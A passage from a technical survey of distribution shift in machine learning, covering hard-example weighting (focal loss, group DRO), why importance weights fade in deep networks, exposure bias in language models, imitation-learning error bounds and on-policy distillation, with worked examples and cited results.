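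The same distinction applies when companies use language models to simulate consumers. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, distinguish between a panel with the wrong mix of customers and one whose simulated customers answer differently from real ones. Reweighting can correct the mix if a panel has too many young city dwellers, but if those simulated customers also show more interest in a product than their real counterparts, only answers from real people can correct that error.

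Their own correction combines the simulated answers with real ones from survey respondents. In simulations where whether people responded depended only on recorded characteristics, the bias stayed below 0.03 as long as either the model of who responds or the model of their answers was correct. When it depended on the answers themselves, the bias was about 0.23, and intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so at most 0.2% of the time.

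## Deep networks: fading weights and neglected hard cases, from 2017

A model can't learn from its training data what to output in regions the data don't cover, or where the right output has changed. Hard cases are different because the training data include them with the right outputs, and the model still gets them wrong. Whether training gives these cases too little weight, as is commonly claimed, depends on how much weight they should have.

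### When hard cases get too little weight

If the training and target distributions are the same, every density ratio is 1, and the plain average already counts each kind of case as often as it will occur. Hard cases may dominate that average, as competition problems did in the earlier example. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, also gives hard cases more influence on each update. It equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. In a yes/no task, its slope with respect to the model's raw score has size $1-p$, which is nine times as large for an example with $p=0.1$ as for one with $p=0.9$.

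The complaint about neglected hard cases therefore needs a further reason. One may be that the target contains more hard cases than the training data, in which case density ratios give the right correction. Another may be that low average error is the wrong goal. A group that makes up 1% of patients can add at most one percentage point to a hospital model's overall error, even if the model is wrong about every patient in the group.

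When a model has limited capacity, minimising the average loss can require it to give up rare cases to do better on common ones. That tradeoff is wrong only if the training loss differs from what the developers care about, as it often does. For example, raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.95 on a hundred examples lowers their total cross-entropy by 5.4 without correcting any mistakes, while raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.6 on one example corrects a mistake but lowers cross-entropy by only 1.8.

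A limit on training steps matters because models learn some things later than others. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, analysed a simplified version of the attention layers in language models. Trained by gradient descent, this model learns one feature at a time, starting with the direction in which the inputs vary most. The parameter $v$ for a feature with variance $\lambda$ initially grows at a rate proportional to $\lambda^2 v^2$, so from the same small starting value, a feature with half the variance takes about four times as long to emerge. If training stops before a feature emerges, the model fails on every example that needs it.

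The remaining reason is noise in the updates, since many small batches contain no hard case. Sampling hard cases more often makes the updates steadier and need not change the objective. Suppose nine easy examples each have a gradient of 0.1 and one hard example has a gradient of 0.9, all in the same direction. The average is 0.18, but a single random draw gives either 0.1 or 0.9. If we instead draw the hard example half the time and each easy one an eighteenth of the time, and divide each gradient by ten times its probability, every draw gives exactly 0.18. The hard example is drawn five times as often but weighted a fifth as much, so its average contribution stays the same. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) cites optimisation research that favours hard examples for this reason.

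### Boosting and focal loss

Most methods that focus on hard cases change the objective. Boosting, which dates from the 1990s, trains a series of simple classifiers and combines their votes. AdaBoost, its best-known form, multiplies the weight of every example a classifier got wrong by $(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon$ before training the next classifier, where $\epsilon$ is the classifier's weighted error. With an error of 20%, the factor is 4, so the misclassified examples then have as much total weight as the correctly classified ones.

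Focal loss applies a similar idea within a single network. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, wanted to train a network that checks about 100,000 candidate locations in each image, almost all of them empty background. They multiplied cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct label:

$$\mathrm{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

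With $\gamma=2$, the factor is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ for an easy example with $p=0.9$ and $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for a hard one with $p=0.1$. The easy example's loss falls from 0.105 to 0.001, while the hard one's falls only from 2.30 to 1.87. This raises the ratio of the hard example's loss to the easy one's from 22 to about 1,770.

The change matters because there are so many easy examples. Suppose an image has 100,000 background locations at $p=0.99$ and ten objects at $p=0.1$. The background accounts for 98% of the total cross-entropy but only 0.5% of the total focal loss.

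On COCO, a standard detection benchmark, the network's average precision was 31.1 out of 100 with cross-entropy and tuned class weights, and 34.0 with focal loss. Focal loss beat cross-entropy for all values of $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 5. With a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0, while a more extreme method that trains only on the locations with the highest loss reached at most 32.8, so easy examples were still useful when given little weight.

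Focal loss helped mainly by giving little weight to easy background, and it had less effect on the balance among objects. In a trained model, the hardest 20% of objects accounted for roughly half of the objects' total loss, and this share rose only slightly with $\gamma$.

Focal loss makes the predicted probabilities less accurate. If a label is correct 90% of the time for some input, cross-entropy is lowest at $p=0.9$, but focal loss with $\gamma=2$ is lowest at about $p=0.69$. The predicted class stays the same, which is enough for many classifiers but not for one used to estimate density ratios.

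### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the goal from the average to the worst case. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into known groups with distributions $P_g$ and solve

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

This protects against any target that mixes the same groups in new proportions, because no mixture can have a higher risk than its worst group. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it multiplies the sampled group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and updates the model using the group's new weight. For example, suppose two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.02 and 0.40. After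 ten updates of both weights with $\eta=1$, the harder group would have 98% of the weight.

Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. A network can therefore reach high average accuracy by relying on the background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from dark. The smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images.

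The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Regularisation means any restriction that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Here it is either early stopping or a strong L2 penalty, which penalises the squared size of the parameters.

| Data | Training | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
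| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With standard training, both methods classified at least 99.9% of every group's training images correctly. The worst group's training loss was then close to zero, so group DRO had almost nothing left to improve. In the smallest groups, the networks had fitted the few training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ERM in this regime. Their conclusion fits the CelebA results but not the 17-point gap on Waterbirds.

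Regularisation stops a network from fitting every training example, so it fits some at the expense of others. On Waterbirds, regularisation alone made ERM worse for the smallest group. With a strong penalty, ERM reached only 35.7% accuracy on that group's training images, while group DRO reached 97.5%.

Fixed weights can provide much of the benefit of group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularisation separately for each method and found that sampling every group equally often gave worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. But on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, equal sampling scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%. Some groups are harder to fit than others even when weighted equally, and group DRO adjusts for this during training. All these methods need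 someone to identify the groups in advance.

### Why the weights fade

Ordinary importance weights also lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats from dogs, with 5,000 of each. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had disappeared for most weightings.

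On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of models that had the same weighting but different random starting points. The first figure is slightly inflated because each of those models' predictions was a majority vote of nine runs. Even so, the choice of weighting seems to have affected predictions no more than the random starting point did.

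Two training points are enough to show why. Put a positive example at $(1, 0)$ and a negative one at $(0, -1)$, and classify inputs by the sign of $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$. The weighted logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is

$$w_1\log(1+e^{-\theta_1}) + w_2\log(1+e^{-\theta_2})$$

Larger parameters always lower it, so it has no finite minimum. Start gradient descent at zero with very small steps, and let $t$ be the number of steps times their size. The parameters then satisfy

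$$\theta_i + e^{\theta_i} = 1 + w_i t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta_i \approx \log t + \log w_i \ \text{ for large } t$$

Suppose the positive example has weight 9 and the negative one weight 1.

| $t$ | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Distance of positive example from boundary | Distance of negative example from boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 6.80 | 4.57 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
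| 10,000 | 11.41 | 9.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 100,000,000 | 20.62 | 18.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Limit | ∞ | ∞ | 0.71 | 0.71 |

At first the boundary stays far from the heavily weighted example. But the weight only makes $\theta_1$ larger than the other parameter by about $\log 9 = 2.2$, while both keep growing. The boundary depends on their ratio, which tends to 1 for any positive weights. The boundary therefore approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

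Soudry and colleagues had proved that gradient descent on the unweighted logistic loss approaches the maximum-margin boundary whenever a linear classifier can separate the data. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and that extra copies of a point don't move this boundary.

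Removing training points can move the decision boundary, which fits another of Byrd and Lipton's results. When they discarded part of one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, measured how fast the effect fades. For a linear classifier on separable data, with weights between $1/M$ and $M$ before they are rescaled to sum to 1, the distance between the current direction of the parameters and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

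$$\frac{\log n + \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^*\log t}$$

$\gamma^*$ is the largest possible margin, and $p^*$ describes how much the maximum-margin boundary depends on each training point. $p^*$ is zero for points far from the boundary. The weights affect how fast training converges, but not the boundary that it converges to. Concentrating the weights on points near the boundary makes the bound smaller, which is an argument for emphasising hard cases. Convergence is very slow, since halving the bound requires squaring $t$.

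Xu, Ye and Ruan proved that for certain neural networks, the margin also approaches its maximum as the penalty shrinks to zero, whatever weights the examples are given. If no linear classifier can separate the data, however, the weights still affect a linear fit, because it must make errors somewhere.

This resembles the earlier result that a correctly specified model needs no weights, but here the network only has to fit the training sample, even if it doesn't contain the true relation. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, so that no rule could be right about every future image, and the weights still had little effect.

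### Bringing the weights back

Stopping training early preserves some of the weights' effect, as the top rows of the table suggest. So does a strong L2 penalty, because it stops the parameters from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training but does not penalise large parameters, did not help in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, remained sensitive to the weights, for reasons that Byrd and Lipton could not establish. They object that penalty strength is an odd way to control how much an importance weight counts.

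Wang, Chatterji and colleagues changed the loss instead. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the score in favour of the correct label rises, so multiplying it by 9 is equivalent to shifting the score by a fixed 2.2. They replaced its tail with one that falls like a power of the score, $1/z^{\alpha}$. For the two points and $\alpha=1$, gradient descent then approaches the direction that minimises $w_1/\theta_1 + w_2/\theta_2$ among parameters of a fixed overall size. This gives

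$$\frac{\theta_1}{\theta_2} = \left(\frac{w_1}{w_2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With weights of 9 and 1, the ratio is 2.08, so the positive example stays about twice as far from the boundary as the negative one. The cube root also suggests why their theory recommends using the cube of the usual weights. When one class is $\tau$ times as common as the other in training and both are equally common in the target, weighting the rare class by about $\tau^3$ balances the two classes' gradients.

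They tested this on 2% of CelebA, which left only 33 images in the smallest group. Using cross-entropy, worst-group accuracy was 43.1% with or without importance weights. The new loss with tuned weights raised it to 53.3%. But group DRO with ordinary cross-entropy reached 60.4%, and discarding images until all groups were the same size reached 72.1%, though that result varied widely between runs.

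Early stopping raised average accuracy with importance-weighted cross-entropy from 79.3% to 84.9%, while changing the loss instead raised it only to 80.7%.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the negative result to weights that change during training, including those of group DRO. Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Every update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the total change in the parameters is too. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such sum fits all the examples exactly, so any weighting that drives the training error to zero ends at the same parameters as ERM.

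For very wide networks, they show that the difference between the outputs of weighted training and ERM shrinks towards zero as the width grows, provided each example's weight settles at a positive value. Small penalties do not help either, because if the training loss stays below $\epsilon$, the outputs differ from those of ERM by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. A penalty has to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse before the weights can matter, as happened on Waterbirds and CelebA.

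Zhai and colleagues accept that losses with polynomial tails are an exception for linear classifiers. Their proofs also assume that training continues indefinitely. They argue that early stopping doesn't solve the problem in general, because other researchers had used it and still found little improvement over ERM on realistic benchmarks. Sagawa and colleagues' large gains came from datasets where the misleading feature was known and used to define the groups.

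### High loss can mean a wrong label

When the groups are unknown, the usual substitute is to train on the cases with the highest loss. If every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the average loss over the worst $\alpha$ of cases is at least as high as any group's average loss. Minimising it therefore limits the worst group's loss. In the example with easy and competition problems, all the errors fit into the worst tenth of training cases, whose error rate is 58%, compared with 40% for competition problems.

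The main objection is that a case may have a high loss because its label is wrong. If 2% of cases are mislabelled and they have the highest losses, they make up a fifth of the worst tenth. Focal loss has the same weakness. It keeps 98% of the cross-entropy for a mislabelled example when the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.01, but only 1% for a correctly labelled example at 0.9. Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as doing the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of outliers.

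In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested the objection on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Two versions of DRO without known groups were less accurate than ERM on the 5,049 original training cases, both on average and for the worst demographic group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then trained a model by ERM, removed the 200 cases with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, DRO was accurate and stable.

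This step alone doesn't show that the removed cases were mislabelled. Some were probably just hard, as *Contextures* (2025) acknowledges in retelling the experiment. The next step tested the effect of wrong labels more directly by flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. ERM got only slightly worse, but both versions of DRO again became much less accurate and less stable.

Their remedy discards the small share of each batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. This improved accuracy and stability on the original data. But a high loss can come from either a wrong label or a correct one that the model has not yet learned, so the method also discards some of the cases that DRO is meant to help.

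### Language models and a few passes

The theorems about fading describe the end of very long training, which language models rarely reach. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it judged to match took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, and at that point the weights still affected its judgments.

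Ordinary text delays the fading further, because a prefix has many plausible continuations and so the loss stays well above zero. Fading could still happen, because most long prefixes occur only once in a fine-tuning set, and a large model trained on the set for enough epochs could memorise what follows them.

In the *Filter-then-Weight* experiments, weighting the selected examples helped in most configurations. An older method that recomputes the weights after every selected example was unstable, and on questions in several languages it did worse than methods without weights. *DataFlex* (2026) cites work by Sow and colleagues in which giving larger weights to examples with higher loss sped up training and improved the final model.

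Gangavarapu and colleagues directly tested whether emphasizing examples that models learn late improves training. They briefly trained a small model on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems with solutions, and recorded how each example's loss changed. They then sorted the examples into two clusters and repeated or augmented those in the cluster with the higher loss. Training on the altered data improved the accuracy of four models with between 0.6 and 2.7 billion parameters, with relative gains of up to 18% (for example, an increase from 20% to 23.6% would be an 18% relative gain).

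The label-noise objection still applies. *ToReMi* (2025) notes that researchers use high loss in pretraining to identify both hard and noisy text. A mathematics example with a wrong solution would also tend to be learned late, so repeating late-learned examples is safest when someone has checked the solutions.

*Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* recommends the opposite, emphasising easy examples, to preserve what a model could do before fine-tuning. Examples that the model already handles well require smaller changes to its parameters, so they are less likely to disturb its other abilities. The target here includes the model's earlier tasks as well as the new one, whereas the advice to emphasise hard examples targets only the new task.

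## Prompts and prefixes that fine-tuning did not cover, from 2022

A language model's input is the prompt if we count the whole response as the output, and the prefix if we count each token as a separate output. Covariate shift can occur in either kind of input. Fine-tuning data may contain the wrong mix of prompts, and even if the mix is right, the prefixes come from responses that the model did not write.

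### Customers' prompts and public tasks

FLAN and T0, both from 2021, are collections of public research datasets with an instruction added to each task. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested how well such collections prepare a model for what people actually ask. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3 on each collection. As a baseline, they fine-tuned another copy on about 13,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers and contractors, with responses that the contractors wrote.

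The contractors also sorted customers' prompts by purpose. Generating text, such as a short story, accounted for 45.6% of them, general questions for 12.4%, brainstorming for 11.2%, chat for 8.4%, rewriting for 6.6% and summarising for 4.2%. Classification, questions about a supplied text, extraction and everything else made up about 11.5%.

The test prompts came from customers whose data were not in the training set. Contractors preferred the FLAN model's response over the baseline's in 29.8% of comparisons, and the T0 model's in 26.8%. InstructGPT, which added reinforcement learning from the contractors' preferences, beat the baseline 73.4% of the time. In direct comparisons, it beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79%.

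Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. It is also hard for public datasets to match the variety of things that people ask for.

Reweighting could help only with the first problem, because it can't add kinds of prompt that the collection lacks. If, hypothetically, classification and question answering made up 80% of a public collection, those tasks would get a weight of 0.185/0.8 = 0.23 and all others a weight of 0.815/0.2 = 4.1. With those weights, 1,000 examples would have an effective sample size of about 297.

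The comparison changed the responses as well as the prompts. The responses in FLAN and T0 came from existing datasets, while the baseline's came from the same team of contractors that judged the models. Part of the gap may therefore be a conditional output shift. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, so the judges were not simply rewarding their own habits. However, this check did not include the FLAN and T0 models.

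InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, even though both were a tiny part of its fine-tuning data. It often replied in English to instructions in other languages. It did worse on questions with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few training prompts contained false premises.

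Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts also made the model worse than GPT-3 on some public datasets, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates on pretraining text greatly reduced these declines and had little effect on how often contractors preferred the model's outputs.

### Prefixes from someone else's response

SFT trains a model on the demonstrator's prefixes, which is usually called teacher forcing. Even if the model would have written a different fifth token, it predicts the sixth from a prefix that contains the demonstrator's fifth. When the model is used, its own fifth token stays in the prefix, and every later prediction depends on it.

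The resulting gap in performance is called exposure bias. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define it as the average loss on prefixes that the model generates minus the average loss on the prefixes used in training:

$$\text{exposure bias} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\theta}[\ell(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_0}[\ell(s)]$$

Here $s$ is a prefix, $d_0$ is the distribution of training prefixes, and $d_\theta$ is the distribution of prefixes from the model with parameters $\theta$. The expression is the target risk minus the training risk, with the prefix as the input.

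*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes exposure bias as covariate shift, because the best continuation of a given prefix may stay the same while the prefixes change. But unlike in Shimodaira's setting, the target distribution depends on the model and changes with every update, so no fixed set of importance weights can correct for it. Many of the prefixes the model generates are also so improbable for the demonstrator that they will never appear in a finite training set.

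The longer a response is, the more likely it is to depart from the kind of text the model saw in training. If the chance of departing is 0.1% at each token, the chance that a 1,000-token response never does is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. For 10,000 tokens, it is about 1 in 22,000. How much harm a departure does depends on what the model does next.

### Quadratic error growth

The standard worst-case analysis comes from robotics and game playing. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied policies that learn to copy an expert, such as a person playing a racing game, and proved that total error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

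A short argument gives the result when the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let the task have $T$ steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert at step $t$, measured on states that the expert reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these chances. Until its first mistake, the policy takes the same actions as the expert and so reaches the same states. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, the policy may be wrong at every remaining step, so

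$$\text{extra cost} \leq \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \leq T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t = T^2\epsilon$$

The table applies this to an error rate of 0.1% per token. In the third column, a model that makes one mistake gets every later token wrong. In the fourth, each mistake affects only one token.

| Tokens | Responses without a mistake | Wrong tokens, no recovery | Wrong tokens, immediate recovery | Bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
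|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 82% | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

Without recovery, going from 100 to 200 tokens almost quadruples the number of wrong tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the bound is useless because it allows every token to be wrong.

The number of mistakes can grow quadratically even when recovery is possible. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each output in a sequence from the previous one. If the error rate is 0.1% when the previous output is correct, the example's formula gives about 284 mistakes in 1,000 outputs.

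### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Ross and colleagues also showed that the extra cost grows only linearly with $T$ if a single wrong action, with the expert taking over immediately afterwards, adds at most $u$ to the total cost. If the expert starts out controlling all $T$ steps and hands them over to the learned policy one at a time, each handover adds at most $u$ times the chance of a mistake at that step, so the total extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. With $u=5$, $T=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, this bound is 5 instead of 1,000.

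However, the error rate $\epsilon$ now refers to states that the learned policy reaches, and ordinary training gives no guarantee about those states. Also, $u$ may be as large as $T$ if some mistakes are irreversible. An expert can easily correct a wrong sign in a calculation, but may not be able to undo the deletion of a file.

DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses the first problem by collecting data from the states the learner reaches. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The policy then performs the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. Finally, it keeps the policy that does best in validation.

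Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average loss that any single policy in the class could reach on the states from all $N$ rounds. This loss can be large if the class can copy the expert's normal behaviour but not the expert's corrections. The result assumes a suitable convex loss and unlimited samples in each round.

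DAgger changes the distribution of the training data instead of weighting a fixed dataset. This is needed when the dataset has no examples from part of the target distribution, but the expert has to say what to do in situations it would not have got into. For long texts, it would be impractical to ask people for the next token after thousands of flawed prefixes.

### When maximum likelihood avoids the penalty

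For about fourteen years, the quadratic bound was the usual argument against training only on demonstrations. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that much of the penalty comes from the choice of loss and from analysing each step separately.

Suppose that the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite class $\Pi$ of policies. The learner picks the policy that gives the highest probability to $n$ complete demonstrations, as supervised fine-tuning does. If the total reward lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

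$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The length of the task does not appear in the bound because the bound depends on the chance that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a response. Up to the first disagreement, the two have written the same text, so this chance is the same whether we follow the learner's response or the expert's. Low loss on the expert's prefixes therefore limits how often the learner goes wrong on its own. Maximum likelihood fits the probability of complete responses, which controls this chance directly, and a disagreement can reduce the total reward by at most $R$.

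A 0.1% error rate per token still gives a 63% chance of at least one disagreement over 1,000 tokens. Under the theorem's conditions, enough demonstrations rule out a chance that high, and the number needed does not grow with the length of the response.

One condition is that the size of the policy class does not grow with length, which is plausible if the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. The other is that $R$ stays fixed, as when only the final answer earns a reward. If every step earns one, $R$ grows with length, and the loss is linear in length instead of constant. Foster and colleagues proved that without further assumptions about the class, even methods that can query the expert during training can't improve on this linear rate.

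If the expert is random, the error shrinks more slowly, like $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. This matters for language models, because a teacher that samples its tokens is a random expert.

Foster and colleagues tested their theory by training networks to copy other networks. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the loss in reward did not increase significantly as episodes got longer. But for closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, longer sequences led to larger losses. They attribute this to the network being copied, which had to be more complex to handle longer sequences.

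The theory also assumes that the model class contains the expert. Similarly, ordinary maximum likelihood can do without weights under covariate shift only if the model is correctly specified. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) studies classes that do not contain the expert. For any objective in the style of next-token prediction, the worst-case ratio of the learned model's error to that of the best model in the class grows at least in proportion to sequence length. Other methods can in principle keep this ratio constant.

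Errors in the demonstrations can bring back a much larger penalty. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a learner that sees only noisy versions of an expert's responses but must do as well as the expert would without the noise. In the worst case, the number of fixed demonstrations it needs grows exponentially with length. Training on the learner's own prefixes can do better, which may help explain why it often does so in practice.

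Asking for corrections can also help when the expert's behaviour is hard to copy but a learner's deviations from it are easy to correct. Foster and colleagues built a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very complex, but a learner that takes a different first action can make up for it with a simple second one. DAgger needs only a few episodes for this task, while learning from fixed demonstrations can require arbitrarily many.

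### On-policy distillation

Another language model can play the expert. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher, which is usually larger. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) points out that SFT on a teacher's text is a form of off-policy distillation, because the teacher wrote the prefixes and the training signal is the token it sampled next. On-policy distillation uses the student's prefixes instead. One round works as follows:

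1. The student samples a complete response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response without changing it and computes its own next-token probabilities after each prefix.
3. The loss compares the student's and teacher's probabilities at every token.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the next round uses new responses from the updated student.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, write this loss as

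$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $s_t$ is the prompt and the student's first $t-1$ tokens. For example, suppose that only two tokens are possible after some prefix. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at that prefix is $0.6\log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4\log(0.4/0.9) = 0.75$, most of it due to the student favouring a token that the teacher considers unlikely.

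This gives feedback on every token, whereas a reward for the final answer gives one number for the whole response. It needs a student that can already write usable responses, so people normally fine-tune the student on the teacher's text first.

Chen and colleagues used the method to repair models compressed by quantisation, which stores parameters with fewer bits and slightly changes the probability of every token. Their compressed models used fewer than three bits per parameter on average, instead of sixteen. They first trained these models to match the originals on fixed text. Across three Qwen models at two levels of compression, this restored 86% of the original performance on questions that required no generated text. It restored 56% on arithmetic word problems, where the smallest original model wrote about 130 tokens per answer. It restored 27% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems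 with answers of about 410 tokens, and 16% on harder competition problems with answers of about 3,200.

Harder problems also have longer answers, so these figures alone don't prove that length is the cause. Many responses got stuck in loops, which is better evidence. The table shows results on MATH-500 for the smallest model. On-policy training also rewarded correct answers.

| | Original | Compressed, fixed text | Compressed, then on-policy |
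|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 27.2% | 10.4% | 24.2% |
| Responses ending in repetition | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Responses that ran out of tokens | 27% | 95% | 53% |

Across four models, on-policy training raised MATH-500 performance from an average of 35% of its original level to 70%. More training on fixed text, with the same data and number of updates, helped much less. The on-policy stage also included answer rewards, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the change of prefixes.

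Longer responses give the student more tokens to learn from, but the extra tokens become less useful. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replayed fixed prefixes and found that performance improved less with each increase in the number of supervised tokens. It suggests the gains shrink because feedback at different positions may lead to similar parameter updates. Its method therefore randomly varies how far into a response the supervision extends.

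Exposure bias can also be reduced without on-policy data. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma* compares training on the tokens the teacher sampled with training on the teacher's full next-token distributions, both on the teacher's text. Mixing the two worked better than using the full distributions alone. The student matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's prefixes, but the reduction in exposure bias more than made up for this.

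Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues explain this by dividing prefixes into "bridges", where one wrong token can ruin the response, such as a minus sign instead of a plus sign in a calculation, and "gardens", where many tokens would do, such as "great" or "excellent". Training on sampled tokens concentrates probability on the teacher's choice, which is safer at bridges, while training on the full distribution preserves variety in gardens. On reasoning and coding tests with seven pairs of models, their mixed methods outperformed on-policy baselines using about a tenth of the training resources.

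### Teachers on unfamiliar prefixes

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher provides good guidance after any prefix the student produces. Two 2026 papers argue that this can fail, because a weak student's flawed prefix may be as unfamiliar to the teacher as the teacher's text is to the student.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, call this reversed exposure bias. Two large teachers, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b, gave the tokens in a four-billion-parameter student's responses lower probabilities than the student did. The researchers argue that this suppresses the student's choices without indicating better ones.

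But that measurement is weak evidence. For tokens sampled from the student, the average of $\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_T$ is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so the teacher would give these tokens lower log-probabilities on average than the student does even if its advice were perfect. In a second, more informative measurement, the teacher's predictions on the student's prefixes differed from its predictions on its own prefixes, and this difference grew with length. But even a good teacher should predict something different after a mistake, so the growing difference doesn't prove that the predictions were wrong.

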